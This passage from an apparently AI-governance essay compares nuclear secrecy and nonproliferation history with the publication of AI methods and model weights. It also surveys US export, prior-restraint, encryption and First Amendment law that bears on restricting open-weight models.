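The AEC did have a reason to treat Bethe differently from a journalist. Manley pointed out that a statement can mean more when readers know who made it. A Soviet physicist would learn little from an outsider's guess about how a hydrogen bomb might work, but if Bethe repeated the guess, the physicist might conclude that Los Alamos took it seriously. By this argument, though, the people who know most about a weapon should say least about it in public, which is awkward in a democracy. The deletions could also show anyone with the original draft which sentences had worried the AEC.

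The censorship probably did little to conceal Bethe's case against the bomb. Readers of the edited version still learned that the flash could kill people across a circle 40 miles wide, as the newspaper report *Hydrogen Bomb* noted that April. The story also reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The episode may have intimidated other scientists more than it informed them. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* describes how the FBI investigated Bethe, Weisskopf and others who disagreed with the decision, and argues that this helped to silence them.

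Manley described how hard it was to follow the secrecy rules, even for people who wanted to. He imagined an AEC employee who wrote a general article about the bomb and left out everything secret. After the classification office approved the article, nine other AEC offices and divisions might want changes. It could then go to the commissioners, a committee of Congress, the Departments of Defense and State, and finally the president, if it had not "expired along the route". Manley accepted that a core of weapons information should stay secret, but he thought the country was making atomic policy with almost no knowledge of the facts.

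### Niels Bohr's open world

Bohr made the most ambitious argument against secrecy. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the Manhattan Project. In a memorandum of July 1944, he argued that lasting secrecy was impossible and that America and Britain should offer openness in return for controls on the weapon. He thought the offer would be most convincing if they made it before anyone used the bomb. He met Roosevelt and Churchill, but that September they rejected his idea and agreed to make sure he was not leaking secrets to the Soviet Union.

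On 9 June 1950 Bohr repeated his case in public, in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*. He believed that countries arm partly because they cannot see what their rivals are doing, so each prepares for the worst and frightens the others. Inspectors could check mines and factories, but a government that hid everything else could still cheat, or at least leave others suspecting that it could. Bohr therefore wanted countries to open up to one another much more broadly, with free access to information and free movement of people.

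Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, later explained in the New York Review of Books that Bohr thought everything that could threaten the world's security had to be open to the world, but that people still needed privacy to make mistakes and correct them.

Openness had to be mutual. Stalin's government kept far more from its own citizens than Truman's did, and it had little reason to admit foreigners who might report on its weaknesses. If the United States alone opened up, it would give away information and get little in return. Einstein feared the bomb as much as Bohr did, but in an earlier article that Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes, he opposed giving the secret to either the Soviet Union or the United Nations and said that only a world government should have it.

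Bohr might have replied that nobody had tested his proposal in 1944, when the Soviet Union was an ally and had no bomb. By 1950 it had one, and the Korean War began 16 days after his letter. The Soviet government, one of the two Bohr most needed to persuade, took 35 years to let its citizens read the letter in Russian. Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, introduced what he called its first publication in that language.

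### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This fitted the Franck committee's forecast well. Groves had expected the Soviet project to take perhaps 20 years.

Spies had helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, which was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and passed detailed plans of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The AEC learned of his spying on 2 February 1950, two days after Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb. The news badly damaged attempts to restore cooperation with Britain.

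Critics of secrecy could say that it had kept American citizens ignorant of things Stalin knew. Defenders could answer that the Soviets would not have stolen worthless information, and that the Fuchs case called for stricter checks. But Fuchs had official access, so no rule about what scientists could publish would have stopped him. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. Soviet physicists could probably have designed a bomb without the stolen information, and getting enough uranium may have been a greater obstacle.

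The hydrogen bomb is a somewhat better test of secrecy, because Fuchs was in prison when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952. Soviet physicists worked out the central idea in 1954 and tested a bomb based on it in November 1955. Historians still argue over whether they got hints from abroad, such as traces in the fallout from American tests. If they did not, secrecy kept the idea from them for about three years.

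### How secrecy loosened after 1953

By 1953 the AEC had declassified all the basic science in its field, according to a later Energy Department statement that Quist cites. In a speech that February, reprinted in *The Open Mind* (1955), Oppenheimer argued that officials should be far more candid with the public about the arms race. In December President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

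More information then came out because of an accident. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected six million. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The AEC could not hide what had happened to the crew. *Experiment in Annihilation* credits the explosion with giving the public its first real look at the hydrogen bomb programme.

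In August 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, mainly because companies wanted to build reactors and Eisenhower wanted to offer the technology to other countries. The act let the Atomic Energy Commission release information if it found that doing so would create no "undue risk". Previously, the commission had to find that publication would do no harm. In April 1955 it began to release most of what it knew about civilian reactors, and that August scientists from both sides of the Cold War compared results at a conference in Geneva.

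In June 1954 the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The new act hardly changed the definition of Restricted Data, and the AEC continued to keep nuclear weapon designs secret.

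## How far the nuclear comparison holds

In the 1960s the AEC's Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection the secrecy around weapon designs gave. It asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They succeeded, but to build the bomb they would still have needed plutonium, which is very hard to make. Whether nuclear history is a good guide to AI depends largely on whether people who download a published model still lack something equally hard to get.

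### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth country with a nuclear weapon in 1960, and American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country" that would come next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore started the Nth Country Experiment in May 1964 to see whether "a few capable physicists" with no secret information could produce a credible weapon design (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*).

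The laboratory picked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and Livermore's computers. When they needed an experiment that a real country's engineers would have carried out, they described it to a committee of senior staff, which replied in writing. The descriptions also had to be written, because the laboratory forbade conversation in case the designers could tell from an expert's facial expression that they were on the right track. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, notes that under the rules on Restricted Data, the designers' own work became secret as soon as they produced it.

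The physicists chose a bomb in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. They thought they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner, but found the plutonium design more interesting and believed it had more potential. Two Livermore reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results. The team completed its report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

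Dobson later recalled that, after they gave their final briefing at Livermore, Frank told them the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Their design was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. The laboratory's written conclusions are still secret, but a State Department notice from the time also called the design workable.

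The result does not show that anyone with access to public sources could have done the same. All three men were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime physicists did not. They also only designed the bomb on paper. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, points out that making the material, shaping the parts and assembling them safely is a far bigger job.

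Livermore's cost estimates give an idea of how much more work it takes to make the plutonium than to design the weapon. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build, or around $600 million in today's money. Running them would cost $10 million a year and take several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium. If they employed 300 people, those workers would put in as much labour in four days as the three physicists did on the entire design.

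This suggests that scarce material did more than secrecy to limit the spread of atomic bombs. Only nine states have them today, although capable physicists could have worked out a design decades ago. But politics also mattered, since countries such as Sweden had the skills but decided against a bomb. Secrecy and scarcity are hard to separate, because some secrets concern how to make the material. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which saved his country years of work. The Livermore team saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test, so secrecy probably protected that design better than the atomic bomb's.

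### What plays the part of plutonium in AI

Several proposals for governing AI treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's offer of peaceful nuclear technology. Under it, countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly restrict access to chips for states that refuse to join.

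The comparison holds fairly well for training. Few companies make the best chips, and someone who reads Moonshot's technical report but has none of those chips is in much the same position as Dobson and Selden without plutonium. But chips are easier to share than plutonium, because a bomb uses up its material, while a company can rent out the same chips to a new customer every week.

The nuclear comparison mostly fails once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them gets the result of the expensive training without having to repeat it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token of text, and running it takes about two. If a developer trained a hypothetical model on 30 trillion tokens, someone who downloaded it could generate 90 trillion tokens before using as much computing as the training did.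 An attack that needed 100 million tokens would use about 1/900,000 of the computing used in training.

Plutonium can't be copied the way model weights can. A country must produce ten times as much of it for ten bombs as for one, no matter how many other countries have already made their own. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI's risks to nuclear ones but notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

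Publishing a method is therefore closer to publishing a bomb design, and publishing weights is closer to handing out the material. Methods that make the scarce ingredient easier to produce fall somewhere in between. Khan's centrifuge designs did this, and so does a paper that shows how to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips. Such a paper could increase the number of people able to build a dangerous model, even if it looks harmless beside a paper on attack techniques. Chip controls would then have to be tighter to have the same effect.

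### What an attacker still needs

Supporters of open release can reply that material for a weapon is not a weapon. An attacker with a large model still needs an expensive server, a target, the skill to tell good advice from bad and, for a biological attack, a laboratory. This argument holds for biology for now, because DNA orders and laboratory work give governments something physical to control, as plutonium does.

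The nuclear comparison is less convincing for cyberattacks. An attacker can rent the hardware and does not need to build a plant that inspectors could find. Judging by AISI's simulated attacks, attackers also need less skill as models improve, though a well-protected target might still stop them.

The Nth Country Experiment also bears on skill. Frank thought the physicists had lacked a vital chance to explain and defend their ideas to experienced colleagues. Papers cannot offer this, but a capable model can criticise a plan and answer follow-up questions, so it may provide some of the expert help that earlier amateurs lacked. It cannot replace practice with laboratory equipment. Nuclear history cannot show how much a model helps in biology, which has to be tested by experiment. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, government AI institutes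 and developers themselves, in their reports, now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

### Visibility, defence and peaceful use

The scarce ingredient is only part of the comparison. The table separates published methods from published weights, because several of the answers differ.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Published AI methods | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
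| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Chips, data and engineers for a training run | Little for small models; a costly server for the largest |
| Who can use the knowledge | States, after years of work | Mostly companies and states | Anyone with the hardware |
| Who does the research | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies, in several countries | The same companies, plus users who modify the model |
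| Can outsiders see preparation? | Often | They can see a large data centre, but not what it is training | Hardly ever |
| Is there a defence? | Very little, apart from the threat of retaliation | Depends on the method | Often for cyberattacks; slow for biology |
| Peaceful benefits | Electricity, medicine and research | Improvements to many later models | Uses across most of the economy |

Visibility matters because it gives a government time to act. A secret reactor needs uranium and gives off heat, so satellites and inspectors have a chance of noticing it years before there is a bomb. A group using a published model for an attack might need only one rack of computers, which looks the same whether the group is using the model to plan a break-in or translate a manual.

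Defending against the misuse of AI is easier than defending against nuclear weapons, because a software company can fix the flaw an attacker would exploit, while no repair can protect a city from a nuclear bomb. Nuclear powers have relied on deterrence instead, which works only when the victim can identify the attacker and hit back. Deterrence is less likely to work against a criminal with a downloaded model, who can hope to stay anonymous, than against a state, which knows that its missiles can be traced to it.

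Restricting AI models means giving up more peaceful benefits than restricting nuclear materials does. Governments could not fully separate peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology either. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But inspectors can count fuel rods to check whether any are missing. A company that uses a published model to find flaws in its own software has the same file as an attacker who uses it to find flaws in a hospital's software, so a rule against having the file affects both.

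The comparison therefore fits training new models much better than using published ones. Encryption may be a closer comparison for published weights, since it is also software that anyone can copy and that honest users need, and American law has already dealt with it.

### A bomb anyone could make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a case he calls "easy nukes", in which governments would have no scarce ingredient to control. In this scenario, Szilard discovers in 1933 that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass can produce a nuclear explosion.

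Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, as he did in reality, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned research in nuclear physics, students forced out of their departments would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Spies could also steal the secret, and foreign scientists could discover it independently. Banning the materials would hardly work better, because glass and metal are everywhere.

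Bostrom expects that people would accept very harsh policing after a few cities had been destroyed. The threat of punishment would be useless against someone who does not mind dying. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause such destruction and could not be deterred, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Police would have to find all of them before they acted.

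To show what this would take, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world income. A bomber could still prepare in a neighbouring country that refused to take part, so he thinks some international authority would have to compel every state to join.

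Such a system would also make it possible to police downloaded weights. The cameras would record what people typed and saw on their screens, so police would not need to break encryption, although the cameras might miss a model already working unattended. A much weaker system would probably leave some private computers unwatched.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether an invention of this kind exists, and he does not say that anyone should build the system. He told a TED conference audience that mass surveillance has "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", according to Futurism's *Big Brother*. He also distinguishes between degrees of danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years without extraordinary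 policing.

By this standard, no open-weight model is known to come close to easy nukes. A cyberattack that wipes a land registry is serious, but a country can survive many of them. Biology is more worrying, and Bostrom suggests partial measures for it that are much less drastic than putting cameras on everyone. For example, a few closely monitored suppliers could make DNA for all laboratories, so that no laboratory would need its own synthesis machine.

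### Objections to the surveillance

One objection to worldwide surveillance is that a government able to stop every attack could also stop every protest, and a dictator who inherited the system could use it to find opponents before they had organised. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively rejects such surveillance, mainly because it would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the recordings, but he leaves open how well this would work in practice.

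A government could build the system and leave it switched off until a real threat appeared. Bostrom takes this seriously because the warning might come only days before the attack, and the system would take years to build. But he also calls it "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only need to switch it on.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply to Bostrom, doubts that the danger is growing. He had seen no data showing that individuals and small groups could do more damage over time, and he quotes Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. This fairly challenges the claim that technology has already made small groups much deadlier. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a single invention could break the pattern, and nobody had released a model like K3 in 2018. Hanson's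 other point, that extreme cases make bad law, is harder to answer, because one can also imagine extreme disasters caused by too much government, and there is no good way to compare the two kinds of disaster.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. Ćirković would rather fight totalitarianism and map in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies. The idea that oppression radicalises some people is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for many imaginable weapons even a few such people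 are enough. By the same reasoning, doubling the number would presumably raise the risk by a similarly small amount, so the effect may matter less than it seems.

These objections suggest that the surveillance Bostrom describes would do more harm than good unless the danger is both extreme and well established. They also count against relying on governments to police open weights after release, because a free society has the most reason to refuse the kind of policing that would work best.

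### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons today

Politicians and company heads now often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* reports that Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, that CIA director John Ratcliffe has also made the comparison, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for oversight. Amodei tells his staff to read a history of the atomic bomb and has compared himself to Szilard. US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

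Musk uses the nuclear comparison to describe the scale of the danger, Altman to discuss inspections, and Wright to call for America to win a race. A person could agree with all three and still have no view on whether developers should publish weights.

In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, cites an essay in which Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than cars or aeroplanes. Daalder asks why governments let companies develop such systems almost without regulation when they would never let a company own a nuclear bomb. This is a good argument for some control over developers, at least if Amodei is right about the danger. It does not show that nuclear-style controls would still work after a developer had published a model.

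A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* rejects nuclear control as a template for AI. It argues that governments can track nuclear material much better than the components of AI, that states built the bomb whereas companies build AI, and that AI has far more uses. It adds that no AI disaster has frightened the public as Hiroshima did, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* reports another objection, that the comparison gives nuclear control too much credit, since its success is still in dispute.

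Gibbons quotes the same article as saying that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. This seems right, since the Smyth Report explained how the bomb project had worked but did not give readers a working part of it. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful in one respect. The head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that others may misuse, much as an American president can order a nuclear strike alone.

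Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reaches a related conclusion without mentioning nuclear weapons. It argues that limits on chips can gain time, but that open models are much harder to contain than physical goods. It also opposes restrictions on American open models, saying users would turn to Chinese ones.

Hatz defends the comparison against critics who dismiss it because the technologies differ, arguing that a difference may show that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for AI. Researchers in her review also draw lessons from nuclear failures. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying that even security as strict as at wartime Los Alamos would not keep key AI ideas from rivals for long. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

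The Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities, also failed. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. The Chinese government might be similarly suspicious of an American proposal that all countries stop publishing powerful weights, since Chinese companies lead in open models and American ones in hosted models.

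## What the law lets governments restrict

No American law makes information secret because it concerns AI, the way the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Officials who want to control a model therefore have to work with general laws on exports, speech and liability. They may want to forbid the model's publication, ban people from possessing or using it, or punish the publisher afterwards, and the law limits each of these powers differently.

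### Where export law stops

US export rules require a licence before certain software and technology can go to some countries or foreign persons. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online text of the regulation (eCFR), exempts unclassified software and technology that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. A company that posts weights for anyone to download therefore needs no export licence, even if it knows that people in China will download them. If the company releases the weights under strict licence terms, the exemption might be in doubt, because it depends on people being free to share the file.

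The exemption also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that an author sends to a foreign journal or conference for publication. Dutch officials, by contrast, required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing his bird flu paper.

U.S. export controls generally exclude published material, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms. The department could in principle add model weights to these exceptions. A court might then have to decide whether the new rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

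The department came closest to regulating weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, unless they were based in America or one of 18 friendly places and took certain security measures. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

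But a note to the entry exempted all published weights. The bureau said it knew of no open-weight model trained with that many operations, and that the benefits of open models, such as safety research by small groups and translation software from small companies, outweighed their risks "for now". It said it would keep monitoring the risks.

The rule also let companies export private, fine-tuned versions of open models without a licence, unless the extra training was very large. The entry set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The bureau's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.

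A second exemption would have covered more closed models as open ones improved. If someone had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a company would not have needed a licence to export closed weights trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, because nobody would have had much reason to steal a weaker model.

Under this rule, publishing Kimi K3's weights would have exempted Moonshot from the licence requirement even if K3 was over the limit. At six operations per active weight for each token, K3's own training would have reached the limit at about 160 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. But if more than a tenth of the training used unpublished text from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable, that addition might have put K3 over the limit.

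Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. No export-control entry now applies specifically to weights, but the department can still act against one company's models, as it did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

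### When a court may forbid publication

American courts are extremely reluctant to allow a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that the government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships, but it left few other exceptions. In 1971 the court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The six justices in the majority did not agree on one test. Justice Potter Stewart, in an influential opinion, wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

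A paper on how to train AI models would almost never meet this standard, because any harm would depend on what readers did with it months later. A working method for breaking widely used encryption might meet it if enemies could immediately use the method to read military messages.

In 1979 a federal judge decided that a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb was dangerous enough to justify blocking its publication. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the bomb's basic design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, wanted to publish his article to show that secrecy was preventing public debate. The government claimed that the article contained Restricted Data.

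Judge Robert Warren blocked the magazine from publishing the article that March. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He considered it less serious to limit free speech by mistake than to allow publication by mistake, which could contribute to nuclear war.

The injunction applied to the magazine and its writer, but other people could work out the same design. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day and did not prosecute Morland or Hansen. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so *United States v. Progressive*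 left open whether the government can forbid people to publish secrets they have worked out for themselves.

An injunction might work better against weights than against a bomb design, because other physicists can work out the design independently, while no other company could arrive at the same 2.8 trillion numbers by reasoning alone. If an American developer had the only copies of a dangerous model, a judge could stop the release by ordering that company not to upload it. After the upload, copies would soon spread beyond the reach of an injunction, as the information did in the case against *The Progressive*.

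### How the government gave up control of encryption code

Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting it without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether publishing the program had been a crime.

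Export officials restricted encryption code in computer files but not in books, and Zimmermann's supporters also took advantage of this difference. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable version of the program, as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version to rebuild the program there.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method along with its source code. He sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and applicants had too little access to the courts. But the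 majority stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The full court then withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may regulate code under a less demanding test because code also makes computers perform tasks. Under that test, a rule must serve a substantial government interest without restricting more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding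 whether the encryption rules met this test, because the government had since relaxed them.

The encryption rules loosened in stages. A 1996 order moved most encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list. The department still excluded encryption from its usual guidance on published material, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). In January 2000 the government let people post encryption source code online if they emailed officials a copy or its web address. That October it extended this to programs compiled from such code, according to the Federal Register (2000). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) later removed more reporting duties.

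The US government could not recover the copies of encryption software already abroad, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption to protect their customers. A government might keep restrictions longer on a model that mainly helped attackers, even if it were no better able to retrieve the copies.

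Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that the code counted as speech but upheld an order against posting it or knowingly linking to it, because Congress had targeted what the code could do and not the ideas in it. The decision probably offers stronger support for restricting weights than any of the encryption cases do. However, people all over the world went on copying DeCSS.

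### Files for printing guns

The dispute over gun files raised similar questions. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, posted plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company it might have broken weapons export rules. Wilson removed the files, but other websites already had them.

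Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one in 2016. The majority reasoned that if it allowed publication and the company later lost, nobody could remove the files from the internet, while delay would do only temporary harm to the company's rights. This reasoning would favour the government in the early stages of a lawsuit over model weights. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech, but the dissenting judge considered the restriction a clear prior restraint.

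In 2018 the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement because officials had not followed the proper procedures. The government later moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's rules, with the special exception for published gun files. Posting a file that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver now generally requires a licence. New Jersey also made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, and Defense Distributed challenged that law too.

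The United States already requires a licence to publish gun files, a kind of computer file that gives its users a dangerous capability. The rule has not eliminated them, but it gives the government grounds to act against an American company that posts them openly.

### Are weights speech?

Weights are harder to classify than source code because people cannot read a model's ideas in a list of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024) therefore argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly instruct machines, while programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. Mark (2025) similarly concludes in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. MIRI, which supervised Mark's project, calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside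 its team's expertise.

By contrast, an article on the legal site Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply their strictest test, under which a law needs a compelling purpose and must restrict as little speech as possible. The article acknowledges that this claim is contestable. A model's answers are easier to see as speech than its weights, the numbers that produce them. But researchers do share weights so that colleagues can examine them, and some methods for removing refusals came from such research.

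Whether weights count as speech may matter less for a narrow law. If a court treated weights as courts have treated DeCSS, it might let a government stop the release of a particular model on good evidence that the model could help someone make a pandemic virus. A ban on every model above a certain size would be harder to defend, because it would also cover many harmless ones. If weights are not speech, the government would need only a reasonable basis for its law. Papers about methods are clearly speech, so the law protects them more strongly than weights.

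Whether model weights are speech was still an open question in October 2026, according to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). He proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless of the answer. This seems prudent, since a licensing law without them could fail its first court challenge, perhaps just when a dangerous model was ready for release.

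In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect it. The judge also had to rule promptly. Congress might apply this to AI by giving an agency 30 days to test a model and then requiring it either to approve the release or to seek a court order to block it. A short deadline would protect developers from long delays, but testers might miss a danger that took longer to find.

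American governments have more freedom to make developers disclose information. In March 2026 a federal judge found that a California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data probably did not violate the First Amendment. He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

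### Banning possession or use

A ban on possessing weights would cover people who had never published anything. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. In 1990 it let Ohio punish the possession of child sexual abuse images, because the market for them harms the children who appear in them. Most people with a copy of a general-purpose model use it for harmless work, so a government would probably need strong evidence of harm from a particular model before a court accepted a ban on possessing it.

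Two advocacy groups argue for broad First Amendment protection. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) claims that the amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case partly on a right to information. But a law against hacking remains valid when the hacker uses a model, even if the model counts as speech.

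The nearest precedent for a ban on foreign models is the Supreme Court's TikTok decision. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted the government's concern that China could obtain data on 170 million American users. That concern applies to an app or a model hosted in China, but much less to weights that an American company runs on its own servers, because the developer need not receive any data.

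Senator Josh Hawley proposed a wider ban in early 2025. His bill would have stopped Americans from importing Chinese models or exporting models to China, including open ones, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. The article argues that an export ban would make open access impossible because developers would have to check who their users were. It also argues that the ban would do little about misuse within the United States.

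Limits on hardware avoid most of the speech questions but raise other legal questions. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had supported a bill that would have given it clearer power over remote access to chips. Congress had not passed the bill when the department issued its November rule, so companies may challenge the rule in court.

### Punishing the publisher afterwards

The First Amendment also limits punishment after publication, though less strictly than it limits prior restraints. Criminal law usually requires some intention to help commit a crime. A 1999 federal law, for example, makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows the recipient plans one. A company that releases a general-purpose model to everyone would rarely have that intention or knowledge.

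Victims can also sue, but they face a similar problem. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely because members of Islamic State used its service. In 1997 an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, after a murderer followed its advice. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. The parties settled before trial, so the case did not establish what a publisher without that intention would owe.

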